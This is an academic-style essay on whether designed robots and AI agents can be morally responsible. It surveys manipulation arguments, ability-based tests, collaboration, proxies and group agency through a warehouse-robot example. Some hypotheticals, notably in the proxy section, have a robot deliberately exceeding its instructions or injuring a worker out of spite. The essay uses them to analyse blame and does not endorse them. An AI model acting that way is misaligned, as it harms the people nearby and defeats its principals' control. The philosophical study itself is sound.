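*In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011) describes McKenna's reply as a six-case argument meant to produce a stalemate. Even a stalemate would damage the case for excusing robots, since evidence that engineers programmed a robot would no longer show that it was not responsible. The philosopher Dwayne Moore argued in 2024 that the leading hard-line replies, by McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson, fail. These replies rest partly on the agent's own perspective. From its own perspective, the judging robot weighs the worker's leg against a deadline much as the driver does. But Beth's new life also looks fine to her, so an agent's perspective is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the agent.

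John Martin Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history, but his objection is that manipulating an agent differs from merely causing it to be as it is. In his view, a person is responsible only if the mechanism that produces their behaviour is their own. In the button case it isn't Plum's, because the neuroscientists interfere with reasoning already under way in a life of his own. In the programming case, Fischer sees no reason to say that the mechanism belongs to anyone else, since Plum has never had another. So Plum may be responsible in the programming case but not in the button case.

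Mele gives an example without the neuroscientists. Diana, who can predict everything in her deterministic universe, assembles a zygote so that the man who develops from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up able to reason and control himself. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer is inclined to say that Ernie acts freely and is responsible, though he recognises that others will disagree. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he prefers a positive historical condition to Mele's negative one. Roughly, a positive condition requires that something has happened to make the agent's values its own, while a negative condition requires only that certain things, such as brainwashing, have not happened to the agent.

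Fischer's distinction has an odd result when applied to robots. A judging robot that hits someone while running on its factory priorities would be responsible, other things being equal, but it might not be if the firm had changed those priorities over the network that morning. A firm could keep its robots from ever owning their values by revising those values every week.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom responds to this reply by arguing that Plum seems to own his reasoning as much in the button case as in the programming case, or at least enough for someone with Fischer's outlook. Other critics think the argument shouldn't start from the button case. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, holds that the manipulation argument, not compatibilism, is untenable, and points out that the argument has more than one relevant interpretation. According to *Direct Manipulation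 Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), direct interference like that in the button case prevents Plum from acting intentionally. If so, we can't infer anything from his excuse in that case about cases in which he does act intentionally.

### People do not choose their formation either

The most common objection to Hakli and Mäkelä is that nobody chooses their own genes, parents or early upbringing. They reply that the kind of determination matters. A person can be autonomous in a deterministic universe as long as her choices come from goals and values that are authentically hers.

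Gudmunsen argues in a doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), that it is not enough for Hakli and Mäkelä to show that determinism is harmless. They also have to show what is wrong with design in particular. Fischer and Frankfurt agree that people can be autonomous in a deterministic universe, but they think designed agents can be too. Mele himself writes that Ernie should strike compatibilists as free and responsible.

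The best argument for this view is probably that a robot cannot give up its values. The devil's agent in Mele's example has values that it can never give up, but Ernie, as Mele describes him, need not have such values. The soldier's son who became a peace activist gave up nearly everything his father had taught him. If the judging robot can never question the importance of punctuality, it really does differ from the son.

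This difference may not separate robots from people. Compulsion in Mele's sense does not have to be caused by a person, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out. Humans cannot easily stop wanting to avoid pain, a desire that evolved and that they did not choose. When the soldier's son began to question his work, he presumably judged it by something he had not chosen either, such as his unease about killing. A robot might similarly come to reject a habit of rushing because it conflicted with a deeper aim that the robot could not reject. The robot and the son would then differ only in how much each could revise.

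If so, the rule-bound and discretionary robots have a strong excuse, since neither can question its rules or its deference. The judging robot's excuse depends on how many of its values it could come to reject, which the example leaves open.

### Learning, randomness and weak design

A robot that has worked in the warehouse for years may behave in ways that surprise its programmers. Hakli and Mäkelä do not think this makes it responsible, because the original reward function guided everything it learned. If it learned to save nine seconds by not slowing down for people, it learned this while pursuing the company's objective. They recognise that this may leave a responsibility gap, since the designers and users may not have foreseen or controlled what the robot did either.

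Courtenage considers a robot whose decisions are partly random, so its design does not determine them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued that such non-deterministic systems are free in the relevant sense. Courtenage compares the robot with a person who rolls a die to decide whether to do something harmful. The person is responsible because she chose to let the die decide, whereas the robot never chose to have a random element or to follow it.

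Courtenage also considers a machine that rewrites its own code. He argues that it can evaluate its design only by standards that come from that design, so each revision preserves the original manipulation. But the same seems true of people, who also have to evaluate their values by other values they already have. Courtenage needs a reason why this regress is harmless for people, and his appeal to their free will assumes that such a reason exists.

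Courtenage's own concession is more promising. Suppose someone builds a robot with the very general goal of making humans happy by being happy itself, gives it a broad definition of happiness, and leaves it to learn the rest from happy people. Courtenage allows that such a "weak" design might influence the robot so little that it would be responsible for what it chose. He compares this with Garnett's view that people are never entirely free of others' influence but can be free enough to be responsible for themselves. He doesn't say how weak the designer's influence must be, or how one could define that threshold.

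A cargo robot is unlikely to have a weak design. The logistics firm bought it to move goods on command, and vaguer goals would make it less useful. Weak design is easier to imagine for a general-purpose AI model that later works as a subagent. Its makers might have given it only broad values, which it would apply to a task assigned by another system. Under Courtenage's distinction, the assignment would restrict its options but not its ability to choose.

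### Agents that evolved

Gudmunsen tries to distinguish design from upbringing by looking at what caused an action. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias define the *causal source* of an action, roughly, as the cause whose presence or absence most reliably matches that of the action. Usually this is the agent's own decision. For example, whether you go home usually depends on whether you decide to. But if a determined kidnapper would take you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper is the source. Gudmunsen adds that only other agents can take away autonomy in this way. On this view, an agent is not responsible for an action if its causal source is something another agent did.

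This explains why parents do not take away their children's responsibility by deciding to have them. That decision has little influence on what a child will do, because chance and evolution determine the child's genes. But a designer's decisions are normally the strongest influence on what a machine does, because nothing competes with them. The designer's intentions do not matter on Gudmunsen's principle, so the robot's case does not differ from Plum's just because the neuroscientists wanted White dead and the robotics company never wanted anyone's leg broken.

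The principle applies to orders as well as to design. Gudmunsen's broad concept of an agent does not require intentional states, so the controlling system could well count as an agent. The discretionary robot goes wherever the system sends it, which suggests the order is the causal source of the trip. Direction alone could then remove the robot's responsibility, whatever its history. But the same reasoning might excuse a human employee who did whatever she was told, and most people would say she should have been less obedient.

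The principle looks even stranger when applied to an accident. Mele imagines someone who passes through an electrical field that happens to alter her brain just as the brainwashers altered Beth's. He thinks she has lost her autonomy too. Gudmunsen disagrees, because no agent was involved. Yet this woman had no more say in her new values than Beth did, so it is hard to see why only Beth should be excused.

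If the principle is right, engineers could produce a responsible agent only if their own choices were not the source of what it does. Gudmunsen argues that choosing its desires at random from a list would not be enough, because someone has to write the list. Generating the desires themselves at random would probably not produce a coherent agent. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve. Researchers already study evolution in software such as Avida, whose digital organisms have developed cooperative behaviour towards their kin. But Avida's designers control the environment and the possible mutations, so Gudmunsen does not count the organisms as autonomous.

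Autonomous artificial organisms would need a simulated world with its own physics, detailed to roughly the level of cells, and an environment varied enough to keep them evolving. Gudmunsen suggests changing temperatures, moving land, and separate habitats. Cooperation would probably evolve there, as it has many times on Earth, and with luck so would the ability to respond to moral reasons. The designers would have to not intervene. Even generating thousands of worlds and picking the one most likely to produce brains might undermine the organisms' autonomy, so Gudmunsen recommends choosing a world at random. The simulation would need a lot of computing power, and the organisms' moral abilities might be of no use outside it.

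Even if all this worked, it would not help much with warehouse robots. A logistics firm would want an evolved agent that was good at moving cargo and did as it was told. If the firm selected or trained an agent for those qualities, the firm's choice could easily become the causal source of the agent's obedience, and the agent would have the same problem as the engineered robot.

Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that the theories constrain their design in very different ways. On McKenna's hard-line view, the robot's history would not prevent it from being responsible, and its makers would only have to give it the right abilities.

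## The view that the right abilities are enough

The third position holds that a robot is responsible for what it does if it has the abilities that make an adult responsible, even though it runs on electronics and engineers gave it its values. This is the same standard people apply to toddlers, whom they excuse because toddlers cannot yet understand or do certain things, not because of what toddlers are made of.

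Philosophers who hold this view disagree about which abilities a robot needs to be morally responsible. Some require only that it learn and act on its own, while others require that it be able to tell right from wrong. The choice matters for a robot that takes orders, because it may lose some of these abilities whenever the controlling system overrules it.

### Why material and origin should not count

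List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, begins his case for robots with companies. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on those goals in line with its representations. Firms and states seem to qualify. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what these organisations do without ascribing goals to them, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think the goals are real. If so, an agent's "hardware" can be biological, social or electronic. He even suggests that a company is a kind of AI system made of people.

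Unlike a company, a robot has no members to respond to moral reasons on its behalf, but List thinks it matters only whether the entity as a whole responds to them, not how. A robot would need a different mechanism, and he did not claim in 2021 that anyone had built one.

List compares designers with parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, instead compares robots with guide dogs. People bred dogs for human purposes and train them for guide work, yet they praise the dog as well as the trainer. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, objects that a trainer works on a nature the dog already has, whereas engineers make a machine's entire nature. This is a version of the objection from history. Sullins gives the usual reply to a similar argument, which is that upbringing and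 culture program people too.

### How closely to look

Whether a robot has an ability can depend on how much of the robot one observes. A shift supervisor sees where it goes and how fast. An engineer with the logs open also sees the radio messages it receives and the rules it runs. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call each such choice of observable features a level of abstraction. They hold that something counts as an agent only relative to a level, and that at the chosen level it must have three properties:

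- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A basic thermostat is interactive because it switches on the heating when the room gets cold, but it cannot change the rule it follows.

Whether the remote-driven robot looks autonomous depends on the level at which it is described. To a supervisor who cannot observe the radio, it seems to set off by itself. At the engineer's level, every movement is a response to a signal. For questions of blame, the right level surely includes the radio, because an investigator who left it out would miss why the robot moved. People therefore can't get whatever verdict they want by picking a convenient level.

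Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, apply this to machines like the rule-bound robot. They distinguish the user's view from the designer's and imagine an agent controlled by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, they argue, the designer can see that it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If the agent can rewrite the whole table and learn, it may meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but the designer still keeps strong moral responsibility.

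Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's actions by a threshold on the features observed at the chosen level. In the warehouse, the threshold might be the maximum force with which a robot may touch a person. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. By this standard, a robot that moves a million pallets safely and then breaks someone's leg is evil. They do not use "evil" to imply malice or anything else about the robot's mind.

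They call this approach "mind-less morality". On their account, an artificial agent can be accountable for a morally good or evil action, meaning it is the source of that action, without having free will or mental states and without being responsible for it. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, assess the approach as a basis for calling AI systems moral agents.

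Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" more loosely than most philosophers do, and they would not say that the robot deserves blame for the broken leg. Their position on blame is therefore closer to the instrument view than the term suggests. They differ from that view in holding that the robot's own actions can be good or evil.

### Acting on one's own while taking orders

Sullins makes a bolder claim, that a robot can be a moral agent with responsibilities even if it is not a person. He asks three questions about it:

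1. Is it significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users?
2. Is its behaviour intentional?
3. Is it in a position of responsibility?

He means autonomy only in the engineering sense. The robot must not be under the direct control of any other agent, so it must not be a telerobot "or be temporarily behaving as one". The remote-driven robot does not meet this condition, even if a computer rather than a person sends the commands, because the controlling system is another agent in the relevant sense.

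The discretionary robot is harder to classify. For most of a shift it finds its own way around, which is all that Sullins's first question requires. But when it reports the obstacle and the controlling system confirms the order, the robot no longer decides whether to drive on. For those few seconds it is arguably behaving as a telerobot, even though it is still steering. The judging robot receives the same confirmation, but it still decides whether to drive on, because it can refuse.

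Sullins counts a robot's behaviour as intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The intention need not be real in any deeper sense. The rule-bound robot fails this test because "the obstacle rule fired" or "the order outranked the obstacle rule" explains everything it does. His third question is whether the robot's behaviour makes sense only if we suppose that it believes it has a duty to someone. His example is a robot nurse that understands its part in a hospital's responsibility to a patient, though he said in 2006 that such a robot was not yet available. For less capable machines in police work and war, he recommends the standard we use for guard dogs, which places most of the blame on the owners and operators.

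The judging robot's conduct in the aisle is poor evidence that it believes it has duties, since it ran into a person it would have a duty to. But people also break duties they accept. An observer would have to look at the rest of the robot's record, such as whether it normally slows down near people and whether it objected to the order before obeying it.

Sullins relies on appearances, so he could be fooled. Players in the game that the robot Robovie judged could have thought it acted deliberately and even owed them an honest count. Sullins's first question would rule Robovie out, but only if the person asking it knew about the hidden operators.

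### Judgement, knowledge and control

List asks for more than appearances. In his view, the fact that we can interpret something as an agent is evidence that it is one, but no more than evidence. He also warns against blaming a machine merely because nobody else seems to be to blame. A hurricane can cause enormous damage for which no person is responsible, and it does not follow that the hurricane is responsible. The thing has to be fit to be held responsible, and he gives three conditions that he applies to companies and AI systems alike:

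- *Moral agency*: it can judge which of its choices are permissible and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- *Control*: it has the control required to choose between its options.

Companies can meet the first condition through procedures such as those of compliance departments and ethics committees. People can challenge such a company with moral reasons and get reasons back, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable". Engineers could try to give a machine the same ability by writing moral constraints into it, or by training it on thousands of situations paired with the morally desirable response. It may be easier to check in advance that a machine will follow written constraints, but moral norms are very hard to write down. Training may come closer to human judgement,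 but it makes the machine harder to verify.

The rule-bound robot fails all three conditions. It has a written rule about braking for obstacles, but following that rule does not involve assessing the situation. List wants a self-driving car to be able to assess situations for itself because, like Véliz, he thinks programmers cannot write a rule for every case. The robot also has no information that there is a person ahead, and it cannot choose between driving and stopping once a valid order arrives. List suspects that some simpler systems are best seen as advanced tools.

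The discretionary robot does not qualify as responsible either, at least for driving on after the confirmation. It might still be responsible for choices that the controlling system leaves to it. Suppose a smarter version could recognise people and make moral judgements, and two aisles led to the same loading bay, one empty and one with a worker in it. If the robot took the occupied aisle to save a few metres, that choice would be its own, even though the system had set the destination.

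The judging robot seems to meet List's conditions. It knew the order would injure the worker, it understood what that meant, and it could have refused. List assumes for the sake of argument that his conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Anyone persuaded by the objection from consciousness or from history will deny that they are sufficient.

### What people demand of each other

These conditions may even be stricter than the ones people apply to each other. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson's idea that responsible agents are the fitting targets of practices such as resentment and praise. She thinks these practices are actually responses to conduct.

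In her example, a man has promised to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. The resentment hurts, and the man may keep his next promise to avoid being hurt again. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the hurt is not what made it wrong. Resentment can therefore train the man to keep promises without making him care about the right reason for keeping them, and afterwards nobody can see which reason he acts on. People seldom ask, and assume that someone who does the right thing does it for the right reason.

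Gogoshin concludes from this that being responsible requires only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. Moral autonomy, which for her means being moved directly by moral reasons, is more demanding, and she thinks only some adults reach it. We should not require it of robots if we do not require it of people. On this view, a robot that can reliably follow the moral norms of its job would be responsible, and she suggested in 2021 that self-driving cars came quite close to this.

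The argument works better for praise than for blame. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after someone does wrong, but she thinks this mainly affects punishment, not their first reaction. Yet first reactions often change. A host who resents a guest for breaking a vase will usually stop when he learns that the guest tripped. Excuses like this are part of the practice of blaming, and they depend on what the person knew and intended.

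Gogoshin's test also gives some strange results. She says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, which suggests that the most persistent wrongdoers are not responsible. The rule-bound robot also lacks this capacity, because it ranks obedience above braking and so will hit anyone in its path if the system orders it to. If its designers swapped the two rules, the robot would have stopped before it reached the worker, and the same simple machine might then pass the test, provided that braking for whatever is in the way counts as following a moral norm.

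### Verdicts on the four robots

The table shows how each test applies to the robot as it drives down the aisle. The column for Floridi and Sanders is about accountability, and the others are about responsibility.

| Robot | Floridi and Sanders | Sullins | List | Gogoshin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-driven | No, once the radio is in view | No | No | No |
| Rule-bound | No, once the fixed rules are in view | No | No | No, but perhaps if braking outranked obedience |
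| Discretionary | Yes, if it learns | Doubtful after the confirmation | No for driving on; possibly for its choice of route | Only as reliable as its orders |
| Judging | Yes, if it learns | Yes, if its record shows a sense of duty | Yes | Yes, if it normally behaves well |

None of these verdicts depends on what the robots feel or how they came to exist. The remote-driven robot fails because another machine makes its decisions, and the rule-bound robot mostly fails because it cannot weigh or change its rules.

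The judging robot can pass while still taking orders because the tests do not require it to choose its own tasks. For Sullins and List, what matters is that orders do not settle everything the robot does. A nurse takes instructions from a doctor but is still to blame if she knowingly gives a patient a fatal dose. Gogoshin does not want robots to have full moral autonomy. She worries that they would pursue their own flourishing, which might conflict with ours, and prefers robots that follow human moral norms.

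The tests give less clear results for AI models that work as subagents. A subagent carrying out a task by itself is not a telerobot in Sullins's sense, though a parent model that can interrupt it has some control over it. It also has at least the outward signs of being conversable, since users can object to its proposals and get reasons in reply. List's knowledge condition is harder to meet. A subagent that starts from a fresh conversation might delete files without knowing that a hospital relies on them. Whether its ignorance excuses it would depend on whether it could reasonably have found out, for instance by searching the other files or asking the parent model.

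Requiring adaptability raises a different difficulty. A language model looks adaptable at the user's level because it adjusts to what the user tells it, but at the designer's level, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour usually stay fixed while it works. By Grodzinsky and colleagues' reasoning, this might disqualify it from being responsible. But a person whose habits and principles had stopped changing would still be responsible for acting on them, so it is hard to see why a robot that already judges well must also be able to rewrite its own rules. Of the proposed abilities, adaptability seems the least necessary for responsibility.

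### Blame or repair

If everyone agrees that the judging robot is accountable for the broken leg, the firm will retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. It would do much the same with a forklift that had bad brakes. *AI and Moral Responsibility*, an essay published by aifutures.org, explains that people may put down an aggressive dog for the same reason they scrap a car that is no longer fit for the road, which is to prevent harm and not to punish it. Himma thinks praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Brey (2014) proposes treating artefacts as "moral factors", parts of an arrangement that have moral implications, instead of calling them moral agents. Treating the robot as a moral factor would be enough to justify repairing it.

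This objection largely succeeds against Floridi and Sanders, since they do not claim that accountable machines are responsible. Finding the source of a harm is still useful. If the robot learned by itself to ignore people near the shelves, rewriting the order will not help. But engineers need to know this kind of thing about any machine.

Defenders of more demanding tests have a better reply. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü argue in *Robots* that responsibility is spread over a network of people and machines, and that assigning some of it to a machine helps to regulate the network without relieving the designers, manufacturers or users of theirs. They think engineers could build a machine for which praise and blame have meaning in the same way that goals and obstacles do. Gogoshin similarly suggests that robots could learn from people's negative reactions. She also distinguishes being responsible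 from being an appropriate target of active blame, so a robot could still be responsible even if blaming it were pointless.

Gogoshin accepts that a robot cannot feel guilty and that the people it hurts may find its apology worthless. She proposes institutions that would make amends on its behalf, and she thinks society should do the same for people who cannot take responsibility for their actions.

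People could also correct the judging robot by reasoning with it, whereas they can only repair a forklift. The injured worker could tell the robot that no deadline is worth a broken leg. If the robot accepted this, it might also refuse to block a fire exit to save time, without being told about fire exits. Blame would then have a purpose, as with Cogley's war robot. But if blame also implies that the wrongdoer deserves to feel bad, the robot's abilities are not enough unless they include feeling.

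The robot might still be the wrong party for the worker to complain to. Sullins adds that when a machine works with other machines or software, we should apply his three questions to the group and, if the group is autonomous, praise or blame it instead of the single machine. The robot that hit her was carrying out a decision it shared with the controlling system, and perhaps with the rest of the fleet.

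## The view that responsibility is shared with, or belongs to, the larger whole

A robot could share a decision with its controlling system in two ways. The robot and the system may be partners, like two people carrying a sofa downstairs. If they drop it on someone, each may be to blame for their part in the accident. Or the robot may be part of one larger agent, as a hand is part of a person. When someone throws a punch, we blame the person and don't assign a share of the blame to the hand.

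These two claims are easy to confuse because both put the blame on more than the robot. But the robot is itself responsible only if it is a partner with a share of the blame, not if it is merely part of a responsible whole. A robot could also be a partner without any share of the blame, which is roughly what the best-known version of the partnership view implies.

### Collaborating under supervision

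Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several kinds of agency that a machine might have within a limited domain, such as traffic:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
- *Principled agency* is pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer does.
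- *Supervised agency* is doing so under an authority that can stop the agent or take over, as a referee can stop a player.
- *Responsible agency* also requires understanding criticism of one's conduct, and being able to defend or change that conduct in response.

Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has the first three kinds of agency but not the last, because it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. The same is true of the discretionary robot.

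Nyholm argues that machines such as self-driving cars collaborate with the people who direct them. A child playing with toys is acting alone, Nyholm says, even if a parent is watching, because the game was the child's idea. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the raking. A self-driving car is more like the child raking leaves, because it does not choose its destination or the traffic rules.

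Nyholm assigns responsibility for supervised robots to people, rather than to people and robots jointly. Suppose an adult and a small child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult is to blame, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two. Nyholm thinks the same reasons apply to people who supervise robots. He accepts that a responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether, or if one appeared on a battlefield out of thin air.

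In the warehouse, the robot's immediate supervisor is another machine. The controlling system starts each trip and can stop it, but by Nyholm's standard it cannot be the responsible partner unless it can understand criticism. If it can't, the responsible partner must be a person further up. To find that person, Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. These may be different people. For example, a shift supervisor might be able to press the stop button, while only the robotics company knows that the robot ranks obedience above braking.

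### Partner or instrument

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that these machines have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Two people walking side by side are going for a walk together only if they have a shared intention, and philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is.

Margaret Gilbert holds that participants in a joint action take on commitments that entitle each to have the other do their part. Köhler argues that only a moral agent could take on such commitments. John Searle holds that each participant must have an intention of the form "we intend to walk". He considers such intentions a basic biological phenomenon, which would mean that a machine could not have them.

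Michael Bratman's account is more favourable to Nyholm. For two people to walk together, each must intend this, and intend that it happens because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. All this must also be common knowledge between them. But a car ride can happen without meeting even these conditions, since the passenger can intend to use the car to get home while the car intends only to reach an address. Scott Shapiro extends Bratman's account to hierarchies, where the subordinate intends to fit its plans to the authority's orders and the authority intends this too. The extended account still requires a shared intention, so it does not help Nyholm.

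Köhler thinks the passenger is using the car as an instrument. People already use agents in this way. A police dog has goals and acts on them, but its trainer is responsible for training it properly and its handler for not setting it on bystanders. Köhler thinks a person who uses a dog with a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander has the same responsibility as someone who uses a partly random machine with the same chance. He even thinks the adult in the bank robbery uses the child as an instrument.

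Nyholm and Köhler blame the same people, so their disagreement makes little practical difference to a car and its passenger, but it is more interesting when applied to two machines. A passenger and a car can do without a common plan, whereas a controlling system and a discretionary robot may well need one. Both machines might store the same delivery plan. The robot would fit its route to the system's orders, and each would update its copy when the other reported a change. Köhler assumes for the sake of argument that a machine has an intention if it has a state that functions as an intention. On that assumption, the two machines could come close to satisfying Shapiro's conditions, and they might collaborate with each other in a fuller sense than either does with the people who run them.

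Collaborating would not make either the robot or the system directing it responsible, because working together doesn't make two agents blameworthy if neither could be to blame alone. Two toddlers who push a vase off a table together are collaborating, at least in a simple way, but neither is to blame.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his theory, people act jointly when each contributes to a collective end, which is an end that each has only because the others have it too. Suppose two soldiers see an armed drone and both shoot at it, though either could destroy it alone. They have the same end, but it is not collective, because each would have it even if the other did not. Two men lifting a piano onto a truck do have a collective end, because neither could lift it alone.

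If two robots lift a piano together, Miller calls it a "joint doing". The robots adjust to each other, but programmers gave them their functions, and they have no intentions that they could be conscious of. He allows that robots could fill simple organisational roles, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. Roles like police officer are different because they include moral rights and duties. He also imagines a central robot that coordinates three large sets of military robots, each with its own joint task. This would copy the structure of a human organisation, but the robots still could not choose their ultimate ends or act for the sake of a moral duty. So in Miller's view, robots cannot bear moral responsibility individually or collectively.

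Miller restricts these claims to existing and near-future robots. The judging robot in the example can recognise a moral reason to stop. It may be unable to choose its ultimate ends, but that alone doesn't obviously excuse it. A conscript doesn't choose the aims of a war either, and can still commit a crime in it. Miller could reply that the conscript is capable of choosing ultimate ends, even if he has no say in the war's aims. That reply reopens the dispute about whether a designed agent can have values of its own.

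### When a delegate shares the blame

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) treats a machine that acts on someone's behalf as a proxy, or delegate, and that person as its principal. The principal starts the task and authorises the proxy to stand in for her.

In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The car's sensors are slow to detect the child in the patchy sunlight under some trees. The car alerts Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits the child. Jacinta, the regulators who approved such cars, and the engineers who decided how the car would behave are all principals. Porter holds that the harm is attributable to all of them as if they had caused it personally, although none of them foresaw it or was in control at the time.

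This means people can fairly ask the principals to justify their decisions, but not necessarily that the principals are to blame. Porter thinks a principal is blameworthy if she was negligent, if she ignored moral questions about the risk (such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit), or if her purpose was not good enough to justify the risk. Jacinta might therefore be partly to blame if she had only wanted to show off a new toy.

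To find out when a proxy shares responsibility, Porter looks at human delegates. A landlord tells his lawyer to evict a poor tenant, and the lawyer does so knowing that the tenant will become homeless. Frances Kamm argues that the landlord is fully responsible for the bad consequences, and that this can make it permissible for the lawyer to act for him. Jeff McMahan replies that a landlord may have a right that nobody stop him from evicting the tenant, but he has no permission to do wrong that he could pass on to the lawyer, who could in any case resign. Porter takes McMahan's side and concludes that a proxy shares responsibility in two types of case:

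1. The task is wrong, and the proxy knows this and carries it out although it is free to refuse.
2. The proxy deliberately goes beyond its instructions, either in what it does or in how it does it.

The judging robot's conduct is of the first type. A robot that was ordered to cross the aisle at walking pace and deliberately went at full speed would be an example of the second. But both types presuppose that the proxy is a moral agent, and Porter does not think any current machine is. She points out that a mosquito pursues goals and can do grave harm by spreading malaria, but it does not act immorally when it bites a sleeping child. Any definition of a moral agent that includes the mosquito is therefore too broad, and she thinks Floridi and Sanders's definition includes it. By the same reasoning, knowing that the discretionary robot pursues goals and can injure people is not enough to show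 that it is a moral agent.

Porter considers it possible that adaptive machines will act out of real regard for others. She thinks this would make them minimally responsible, but never solely responsible while they are proxies. The last claim seems too strong. Suppose the firm took every reasonable precaution and the controlling system ordered the judging robot to wait, but the robot drove into the worker out of spite. If a human employee did this, we might well blame the employee alone. The firm would still have to justify using such robots, but by Porter's own distinction that is not the same as being to blame.

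Porter's principals are people, but in the warehouse the firm delegates the running of the fleet to the controlling system, which then delegates each trip to a robot. The natural way to extend her account is to trace responsibility for the harm through the controlling system to the people behind it. The system would share the responsibility only if it met the same two conditions as the robot, for example by knowing that the order was wrong and being free not to give it.

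### Blaming the whole

If the robot is like a hand, it must belong to some larger agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agents offers a way to tell whether such an agent exists. Their definition of an agent, as Köhler summarises it, closely matches the one List uses for companies and AI systems. A fleet can meet that definition as a whole. Its map shows a pallet in bay three, its schedule requires the pallet in bay nine, and it sends a robot to move it. No single robot needs to hold both the map and the schedule.

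To be responsible, the fleet would also have to be able to make moral judgements, one of List's conditions for both companies and machines. It matters which part of the fleet has that ability. Suppose the controlling system can recognise people, understand what an injury means to them and call off a delivery, while the robots only follow rules. The robots are then much like its hands, and blaming the fleet amounts to blaming the controlling system.

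Suppose that robots that can make moral judgments work for a simple scheduling program. Every robot can tell that an order is wrong, but nothing it reports can change the schedule. The fleet as a whole may then be unable to respond to moral reasons, even though each robot can. A company can have the same fault if it employs decent people but gives them no way to raise concerns. Blaming only the fleet would excuse the one robot that knew a worker was about to get hurt.

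Some philosophers deny that the whole is a responsible agent. The standard view, as Hakli and Mäkelä call it, does not count groups, animals or robots as responsible agents. Miller holds that collective ends exist only in the minds of individuals. Porter also rules out groups that are agents over and above their members, though she thinks her account could apply to them if they exist. On these views, "the firm is to blame" can only mean that some of the people in it are to blame.

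The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson goes much further than List and Pettit in the other direction. The central idea of *Beyond the Skin Bag* (Hanson 2009) is extended agency, the view that if an action needs several people and things, the agent is all of them together. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student plus the database, hardware and software. A man with a gun is a different agent from the same man without one, because he can do different things. Hanson's main example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients for donated organs by criteria such as compatibility, age and waiting time. He thinks responsibility for its rankings need not lie only with the programmers and users.

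One might object that nobody punishes the computers. Hanson answers that punishment comes after a judgement of responsibility, just as trials decide guilt before the penalty, so it cannot be a condition for that judgement. He also thinks some penalties target a combination of things. Suspending a reckless driver's licence separates the driver from the car, and taking a toy away from a child who won't share it separates the child from the toy. He points out that in each case neither would have caused the trouble alone.

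This reasoning includes too much, because by Hanson's test the injured worker also seems to belong to the offending combination. If she had not been kneeling in the aisle, no one would have got hurt. Keeping people and robots in separate aisles would break up the combination and would be a sensible safety measure, but it would not imply that she was partly to blame. Giere (2008) made a related point in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, a reply to an earlier paper by Hanson, arguing that being causally necessary for an outcome is not enough to make an object morally responsible for it.

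Hanson's idea is more plausible for a person who thinks with the help of a machine. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat a person using such an AI "extender" as a hybrid system. They argue that an extender can either enhance the user's moral agency or undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility. Suppose the shift supervisor sees the warehouse only through software that selects her alerts. The software might let her protect far more people than she could by walking around. But if it leaves out the robot's report of an obstacle, she may be less to blame for the injury than a supervisor who saw the report. It doesn't follow that the rest of the blame falls on the software.

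### Can a part have a share?

Christian Neuhäuser combines the two claims. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which argues against him, reports his view that people and machines acting together can form a hybrid agent that may satisfy the conditions of moral agency. In his view, the machines are relatively autonomous parts of this agent, so they carry some responsibility for their part in what it does.

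This view would fit the warehouse case, because the logistics firm has human members who understand what an injury is, and the discretionary robot makes real choices about its route. But a part does not share responsibility just because the whole is responsible. If a chemicals company is responsible for polluting a river, the pump that moved the waste is not responsible for any of the pollution.

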